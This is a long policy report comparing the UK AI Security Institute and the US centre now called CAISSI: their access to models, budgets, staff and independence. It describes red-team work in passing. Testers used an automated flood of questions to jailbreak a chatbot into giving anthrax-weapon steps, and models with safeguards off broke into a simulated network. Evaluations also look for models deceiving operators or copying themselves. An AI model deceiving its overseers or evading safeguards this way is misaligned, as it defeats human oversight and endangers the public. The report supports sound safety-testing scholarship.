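# Whether insulating AI safety bodies costs them model access, expertise and influence

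## The UK and US institutes and what they depend on

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. Several other countries, including Japan, Canada and Singapore, have since set up similar bodies. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both report their findings and advise their governments, but neither writes rules or licenses products.

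The UK and US institutes both sit inside departments that also want the AI industry to grow, and both have access to unreleased systems because the developers allow it. Some people think this closeness makes the institutes' work possible, since it brings early access, skilled staff and the attention of policymakers. Others think it lets companies and politicians sway the testers' judgement or silence them. The disagreement has become more pressing in 2026. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, were involved in security incidents during testing, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes growing pressure on governments to regulate.

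### Testing a model before its release

A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. Its developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers until the network can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the list changes every few months. Developers don't program a frontier model's abilities in one by one, so even they learn what it can do largely by trying it out. In September 2026 the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a government spokesperson in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, and by October it was working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

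The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, describes model evaluations as thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties and sets out four areas to begin with. Testers would examine whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, and whether it could cause wider harms to society such as manipulation and bias. They would also try to break the model's safeguards, and look for signs that it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

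New York Times reporters Satariano and Mozur watched the safeguard testing. The Arabic version of their report, *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but after the testers used a purpose-built algorithm to flood it with thousands of automated questions, it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the then-latest version of ChatGPT. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and tells the testers the result.

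Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it to the public. If testers find a weakness, the developer can still strengthen a safeguard, restrict who may use the model or delay the launch. After release, anyone who finds the same weakness can exploit it.

Developers test their own models, but in 2023 the UK government gave several reasons for governments to test them too. Companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced models internally, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also draw on very sensitive national security knowledge that only a government can supply. Finally, ministers needed to understand the technology better to regulate it well.

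According to the founding paper, evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, and the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a decision to release it. The American body took the same position. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich 2025) that he and his colleagues worried about looking like a certification agency. Their tests covered a narrow set of risks and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

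### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had launched earlier in 2023. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose secretary of state presented the founding paper to Parliament. Ministers asked it to evaluate models, do basic research on AI safety, and help companies, governments and researchers exchange information. They said explicitly that it was not a regulator. They also expected it to be good for business, since safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain.

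The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Bias, which the founding paper had listed among the harms to evaluate, would no longer be a focus, although Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. The same announcement included a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. A different unit had negotiated it, but Kyle was responsible for both that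 unit and the institute.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) also gives that department responsibility for AI strategy and for the adoption of AI across the civil service. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The institute is therefore nearer to the prime minister, but it still shares a department with people whose job is to promote AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

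Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, did not welcome the upheaval and warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT. The reference to DSIT is out of date, but "directorate" is informative because it means an internal division of a ministry rather than a body that Parliament has set up by law with its own board and duties.

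The institute's senior posts have tended to overlap with the prime minister's office. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) was published in the joint names of the department, the prime minister and the AI minister, which suggests that the government makes appointments at this level. Two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, now run the institute, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, the most recent public record of who holds the job.

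### The US centre

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined from the White House in February 2024.

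Reich points out that Congress never authorised the US institute or voted money for it, so the Commerce Department paid for a small staff out of what he calls "couch change" in its budget. He thinks one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford had lent him under an American law that allows outside organisations to pay for people to work as federal employees.

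In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role was more or less the same. It would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and act as the industry's main contact in government.

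CAISI took its latest name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, following a change in the president's vocabulary. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts that Donald Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" that September. Federal agencies adjusted, and by the end of the month NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*.

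CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to help business. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* quotes the department's mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". It also reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State because that mission could conflict with safety.

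The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November Associated Press dispatch in La Nación, reports that the head of NIST has been acting director since then. It calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but it also reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, so the description is weak evidence of independence.

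### Money, staff and legal standing

The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Legal status | Division of a ministry, set up by ministers | Division of a federal agency, with no role set out in statute |
| Annual budget | £66m, before new money announced in October 2026 | $10m, or about $15m with a loan |
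| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No public headcount; under a third of the UK figure, by Transformer's account |
| Leadership | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors; Ian Hogarth, chair; Jade Leung, vice-chair | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting director |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree, mostly because they count American money differently. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American. It counts about $15m for the US centre in 2026, made up of $10m appropriated by Congress and half of a $10m loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios roughly match a British budget of £66m, which is about $88m at the exchange rate in Satariano and Mozur's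 report, or 5.9 times $15m and 8.8 times $10m.

Larger British sums are also reported, but they are not annual budgets. Mint's *AI oversight* cites £240m that the institute received from the government in 2025, alongside the £66m a year. Satariano and Mozur give £360m of government backing without stating a period. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120m, but The Straits Times report does not state a period either, so the sum cannot yet be compared with annual budgets. The AI Security Institute also claims priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

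Staff numbers are even less certain. The UK institute reports over 100 technical staff and also has policy and operations teams. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the US centre but gives no number for either. That would make the US team about thirty people if the comparison covers only technical staff, and larger if it covers everyone.

Congress could make the US centre more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House science committee took up in June 2026, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20m. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have authorised $100m. Neither proposal includes a power to demand a model from a developer.

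### Access by consent

Testers in both countries get models through voluntary agreements, under which developers share them without being legally required to. The American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms: the government would receive major new models before and after their release, the two sides would do research together, and the testers would suggest safety improvements to the companies. More detailed documents governed how the testers accessed a model and when they could share information about the results. The UK institute has similar agreements with the major developers.

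Companies have had their own reasons to sign. Reich did not take part in the original 2023 negotiations, but he doubts that they were difficult. A developer that lets a government test its models can say that it is not the only one evaluating them, and it has some protection against liability if a disaster follows. Reich reported in March 2025 that, as far as he knew, no company had left the arrangement after the change of president. These reasons explain well why developers cooperate while it suits them, but they give the testers no remedy if that changes.

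The law currently offers little help. The Commerce Department used its export powers in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, but the centre does not hold those powers and had only a marginal part in the decision. Transformer notes that no one in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to heed the centre's findings. In Britain, whether to legislate is still an open question. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

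Ministers therefore have to negotiate for access that a legal power might otherwise secure. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* covers a speech Narayan gave after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. In it, he described weeks of talks with the US government and the companies "to retain access". He was confident of the result but did not claim it was permanent. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about that. The US centre does not have to persuade a foreign government, but it needs the support of its own, which can replace its director within a week. Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model, so each depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests and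 on the politicians above it.

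## What insulation means, and the argument against it

Insulation is any rule or institutional placement that protects a public body's decisions from outside pressure. A safety body, a public body that tests or oversees advanced AI, can face pressure from a department that wants the industry to grow, from politicians, and from the companies whose models it tests. A rule that blocks one of these pressures may not block the others, so people who call for an "independent" AI institute can want different things.

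### Three kinds of insulation

Separation from promotion means placing the body outside any department charged with growing the AI industry. Officials responsible for investment and adoption have a reason to play down a finding that might scare off customers. Neither institute has this separation. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department. The UK institute is in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet alongside the AI Taskforce, which has a growth remit, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026).

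The two also share people. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott as the Taskforce's head. Ilott was the institute's director when *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Jade Leung, reviewed its early work. Leung advises the Taskforce on security while serving as the institute's vice-chair. According to the Cabinet Office announcement, when she gave up her full-time posts, the AI minister thanked her both for building up the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK". Growth zones are areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

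Political insulation means limits on the power of ministers or the White House to direct, dismiss, defund or silence the body. Common devices are fixed terms for directors, multi-year budgets and a legal duty to publish. By Mint's figures, the UK institute received more than three years' worth of its budget in 2025, but no statute protects the director of the UK institute or the US centre, or obliges either body to publish. Peter Kyle told the UK Parliament in 2025, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", and he needed no vote to do it. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The UK institute still publishes its research because ministers allow it to.

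Distance from developers means limits on hiring from the companies tested, taking their money, working jointly with them or keeping their secrets. Both institutes are close to the companies in most of these ways. The UK institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Mint reports that its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which presumably protect company information as well as the government's. The US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. However, taxpayers fund both institutes, not the companies. A report summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon found that some analysts saw the first institutes' relationship with industry as a risk to their impartiality.

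A government can increase one kind of insulation without changing the others. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would give the US centre a basis in law. Transformer expects this to protect the centre from political influence, but the centre would stay in the Commerce Department. The bill would also require a study of moving it out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce. Moving it to the Department of Energy would free it from Commerce's growth mission but would not change the president's power over its director. That move might also bring the centre closer to developers, because the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The White House put more distance between the centre and Anthropic when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, but it did so by using the power that political insulation would limit.

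Insulation limits what others can do to a safety body. It is separate from legal power over developers, such as the power to demand a model, delay a launch or impose a fine. A government can have plenty of legal power and very little insulation. The Commerce Department had the legal power to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president. University laboratories are usually free to publish what they like but unable to make a company do anything.

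### The closeness argument

The case against insulation usually appears in pieces, in speeches and interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A safety body needs access to models, expert staff and influence over decisions.
2. Closeness to industrial policy and to developers supplies all three.
3. Insulation reduces that closeness.
4. Nothing else would supply access, expertise and influence as well.
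5. The loss would outweigh the gain in impartiality.

If all five are true, insulating a safety body makes it worse at its job.

How much a safety body needs early access to models depends on what it is for. Early access is vital if the main task is to find flaws that a developer can fix before launch, but it matters less for other work. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* urged the UK institute to work with sector regulators to test AI in the particular settings where people use it. Much of that testing can happen after release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the institute could also support Britain's private AI-testing firms and lead research on verification. A body that did more of this work would have less to lose by annoying developers, whatever kind of insulation it had.

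The claim that closeness supplies these things combines two claims. Closeness to ministers might bring money, a hearing and help in negotiations, which bears on political insulation and separation from promotion. Closeness to developers might bring models and people who know how to test them, which bears on distance from developers. Both claims depend on closeness having caused the success, but other factors could explain it. Reich thought companies cooperated partly because a government test gives them some protection if something goes wrong, which any credible government tester could offer. Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* attributes the US centre's good reputation with industry and officials to the rigour of its evaluations. Links with the intelligence services may matter too. Transformer reports that the UK institute's interim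 director, appointed in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which is neither an AI developer nor a department for growth.

Insulation from developers reduces closeness to them almost by definition. A body that may not hire from AI companies will employ fewer people who have worked at one. It is much less clear that other kinds of insulation have this effect. A safety body outside a growth department could still recruit from OpenAI, and a director whom ministers could not dismiss could still brief the prime minister. Political insulation might even help a body keep and attract staff. Ian Hogarth warns that civil servants leave after random reorganisations, which is in effect a complaint that prime ministers can reorganise too easily. Transformer likewise suggests that a secure legal basis might help the US centre attract talent.

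The argument that nothing works as well as closeness depends on legal power being a poor substitute. Legal power looks like a good substitute for some forms of access, because a law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is a poor one for expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the US centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a launch, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore work only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Britain faces a further difficulty because the main developers are American. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a company could launch elsewhere first. As for influence, a law could require ministers to reply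 publicly to a safety body's findings, but it could not make them act on those findings. The better legal power substitutes for closeness, the less a safety body loses from any of the three kinds of insulation.

Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how much pressure distorts a body's judgement now and how much of that pressure a particular kind of insulation would remove. Economists call a steady bias towards the industry "capture". If ministers and companies hardly ever interfere, insulation isn't worth even a small loss of access. If they interfere often, findings from early access may never reach anyone outside the government and the company.

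The argument against insulation most often goes wrong because the meaning of "closeness" changes partway through. If hiring from developers is what makes testers good at their work, that would be a strong reason not to ban such hiring, but it wouldn't justify keeping the testers in a department responsible for growth or letting a minister decide what they may publish.

### Who defends closeness

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defends both working with companies and working inside government. Computer Weekly quotes him praising "working directly with developers to test leading systems, find vulnerabilities and fix them", and saying that the institute was building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". He is also wary of putting legal powers first. When Reuters asked him about compulsory testing in August 2026, he said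 he would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, but that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He called Britain's early access "really, really unique". His reasons support cooperating with developers and having scientists in government, but they don't explain why those scientists should share an office with a growth taskforce.

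Marta Granados Hernández makes the case for hiring from the companies in an article for CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America. She argues that recruiting from DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped the UK institute win developers' trust. She was a Google public policy fellow when she wrote the article, and Google owns DeepMind, so she is not a disinterested source. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and now runs an AI start-up, told her that the institute succeeded because of early political will, "freedom to operate", funding and talent.

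It is odd to list freedom to operate as a benefit of closeness, since it means that the rest of government left the institute alone. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, had made a similar point in an early proposal for a national AI laboratory called Sentinel, warning that a "business-as-usual public lab will fail" (reproduced in part in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*). The think tank's later report recommended preserving the AI Safety Institute's independence, according to Margetts, McBride and Mökander (2024) in *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The think tank's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* adds that a separate regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, but that people disagree about when, because the science and the standards are still immature. A government can evidently want a unit to be fast and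 unusual and also want it to be independent.

Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, takes a position between the two camps. He wants testers who are separate from the companies, but he sees no need to separate them from elected politicians. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and called that "the job of democratic institutions".

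The American case for closeness is mostly about closeness to the White House. In October 2026 CNA carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to decisions on AI. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The plan would reduce political insulation, but it would also take those officials out of a department whose mission is economic growth, so the official's argument does not support housing a safety body in Commerce.

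### Who defends independence

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main demand, made in 2024, is that Parliament replace voluntary arrangements with statutory powers. It argued that the UK institute's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It has also objected to political steering. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, criticised Kyle's change to the UK institute's remit.

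The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, worries about both politicians and companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works there, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in powerful public institutions. She also wrote the group's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) with Nicholas Garcia. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that chose to take part, and assign auditors to companies. Companies would still provide the money but could no longer choose an auditor likely to please them.

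Garcia and Siegel Singh turn to private auditors partly because they think American law has made independent agencies harder to protect. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. If they are right, Congress could make the US centre permanent by law and still be unable to protect its director from dismissal.

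Members of Congress who have considered moving the centre out of Commerce want to separate it from the promotion of industry. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* instead proposes a permanent agency, authorised by Congress and staffed by well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of superintelligent AI, has proposed a regulator with enforcement powers for each country. It would put the American one outside the Commerce Department. It calls the British one independent but would place it under DSIT.

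British parliamentary committees have concentrated on legal power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement", and ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants it to be independent. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises a more detailed plan from the Commons business committee. Under this plan, a new regulator, separate from the UK institute, could pause risky training, prohibit a launch or suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament.

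This division of labour is probably the best reply to the closeness argument in the British debate. The institute could stay close to developers and keep any benefits of doing so, while a different body made the decisions that companies have most reason to influence. It also explains why full political insulation might be a mistake, since deciding what risks a country should run is a political choice. Its weakness is that even an independent regulator could be misled by relying on the institute's findings, if closeness to developers had softened them.

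| Who | What they want | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan | Scientists inside government working directly with developers; regulation only if it would help | None of the three kinds of insulation |
| White House official | The US centre's leaders nearer to the president's decisions on AI | Less political insulation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Statutory powers in place of voluntary arrangements | More legal power |
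| Federation of American Scientists | Nonpartisan experts; a clearinghouse that assigns auditors | More political insulation and more distance from developers |
| Some members of Congress | The US centre outside the Commerce Department | More separation from promotion |
| Brookings | A permanent agency authorised by Congress | More political insulation |
| Commons business committee | A new regulator alongside the UK institute | More legal power, held by a different body |
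| ControlAI | A regulator in each country | More legal power in both; separation from promotion only in the US |

### Two bodies with the same staff

Suppose two safety bodies have the same staff, budget and powers, and neither can force a developer to share a model. One belongs to a ministry for growth and answers to its minister, while the other answers to the legislature, as Britain's National Audit Office does when it examines public spending. Any difference that develops between them must come from their placement.

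Most of a developer's reasons for sharing a model would apply whether the testing body answered to a minister or to a legislature. Either body could find flaws and let the company say that public officials had tested its product. But a minister can offer more in return than a legislature can, such as help with a data-centre site or a public contract. A company might also fear that a legislative committee would demand to see confidential results. On the other hand, a minister who is courting a company's investment may not want to complain when it shares a model late, while a committee chair would be free to do so.

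Foreign pressure is a harder case, because only ministers can negotiate with another government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British testers regained access 17 days after news broke that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models. Ministers could hold the same talks for a body that answered to Parliament, but they might not try as hard if it regularly embarrassed them. Overall, the ministry's body would probably have somewhat better access.

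Whether a body sits inside a ministry would matter less for hiring. Salaries and the speed of recruitment depend on the rules that politicians write for it, and they could write the same rules either way. Some specialists would choose the ministry to work near political power, while others would prefer an employer that a new prime minister could not quickly move to another department.

The biggest difference would be in who listens to the testers. A minister's own testers can warn him privately before a launch, while he can still act. The legislature's testers would more often publish a report and wait for a committee to take it up. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that in November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs the UK institute believed AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control them. He might not have quoted an outside body so readily.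 But officials don't always listen to testers inside government either. The US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before its own department blocked it, and to have had little effect on the decision.

A minister whose testers report to him in private can also keep their findings secret. Suppose that the ministry's body, with its better access, finds ten dangerous flaws in a year, and the legislature's body finds eight and reports them all. If the minister suppresses one finding, the public and the rest of government still learn of more flaws from the ministry's body than from the legislature's, but if he suppresses three, they learn of fewer. This comparison treats every flaw as equally serious, although a minister has most reason to hide the worst. It also leaves out flaws that developers fix without the public hearing of them, which would count in the ministry's favour.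 The comparison is hard to make for the real institutes because, although developers and testers publish many of the flaws they find, nobody publishes a list of the findings that a government has suppressed.

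## Model access

The argument for closeness looks strongest on model access, because a safety body can't test a model it doesn't have. But pre-deployment access varies, and testers will learn very different things depending on what they are given. One may get a few days to type questions into a nearly finished product, while another gets a month with the safeguards off and the developer's own test results.

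### What each level lets a tester find out

Outside testers differ in how much of a model they can see, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks how much testers can see, from black-box, where they see only questions and answers, to white-box, where they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings.

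| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | The public product | Flaws an ordinary user could meet, too late for a fix before launch |
| Black-box | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safeguards off | Many dangerous abilities and some ways round the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, and the chance to train the model further on the tester's own data | Rare behaviour, and abilities hidden beneath trained refusals |
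| White-box | A full view of the internal calculations, and the means to change them | Behaviour that questioning alone can miss entirely |

Black-box access varies in what the developer provides. A developer can supply a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers, or reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When a model fails to explain how to make a weapon, the chain of thought can help testers tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing. Testers still can't try every possible question, so their results depend on how good their questions are.

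Grey-box access removes some of that guesswork. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the developer also shares the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can calculate directly how likely the answer is.

Whether the safeguards are on matters as much as depth. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user could get from the product, while tests with them off show what the model could do for someone who had found a way past them. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published a test of two OpenAI models with the safeguards off. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and take control of its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net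 Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With the safeguards on, the models might have refused the task, and the institute would have learned about their refusals rather than their abilities. The network had no human defenders, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than the testers intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company.

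Short deadlines limit what testers can do, whatever their level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Building tests in advance helps. The Zero Energy cybersecurity test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it lasted 15.4 hours. Testers also need money for computing. In August 2026 MLex reported a warning from the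 institute that cheaper evaluations could underestimate what models can do.

Testers can interpret their results better if they know what data the developer used, how it set up the product and what its own tests found. Developers sometimes share very little of this. OpenAI assured METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but an evaluator cannot check such a claim from an assurance alone. Testers also need to know which version they have. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer changes a model after the test and releases a version that may behave differently.

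Developers have good reasons to limit this access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists the security risks of outside access, including model theft, stolen logins and access that continues after it should have ended. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design. Developers therefore have reason to favour testers with strong security, regardless of how lenient those testers are.

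### 2023 to 2025: the developers decide

Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the UK institute early access to their most advanced models. By May 2024, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had not provided it for their latest models. When developers did grant access, they usually let testers only send questions to the model through an API, a connection between computer programs, and did not let them examine its training data. The UK institute already belonged to DSIT and had been a prime minister's personal project, so closeness to government was not enough to make developers keep their promises.

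Access improved that summer. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US institute in August 2024, Anthropic was already sharing some models with the British testers, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*. That was at least six months before Anthropic reached a growth agreement with the British government in February 2025, so the growth agreement can at most have helped to keep the access going or deepen it. In the DSIT (2025) press release, Anthropic looked forward to improving public services and promised to keep working with the British institute on evaluations. Peter Kyle told his Munich audience that the government's work on AI risks was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

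Access did become deeper. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems from several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, internal security information and data from its classifiers (Ticong, 2026, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The company changed its defences in response to their findings. OpenAI took part in similar work, and by October both companies had reported voluntary collaborations with the British and American testers (Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*).

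In the same period, however, the British testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic was willing to trust them with confidential information but apparently not to give them a month with a model before launch. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. For each unreleased model, the developer decided how much testers saw and for how long.

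### 2026: Washington decides

In April 2026 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other governments were "extremely interested" in learning from the work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Ministers gave different impressions of why the institute had such access. One told the House of Lords in June that developers respected the institute and that this was "why it has early access" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The security minister, in *security ministers speech to cyberuk 2026* (2026), mentioned the Mythos test just before praising OpenAI's decision to make Britain its first permanent home outside the United States, but he did not claim that one had led to the other.

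American access grew too. In May the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total isn't comparable with Britain's 30, because one model can go through several evaluations.

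The companies may have signed in the hope of avoiding being forced to submit to testing, and not only because they liked the testers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a system of government clearance for new models. The timing doesn't prove this motive, since the companies must have been negotiating before those reports appeared, but they may already have known what the White House was considering.

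In June the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. British testers still had access to Mythos 5, according to Ticong, although Anthropic had otherwise restricted it to selected American organisations after a US government review.

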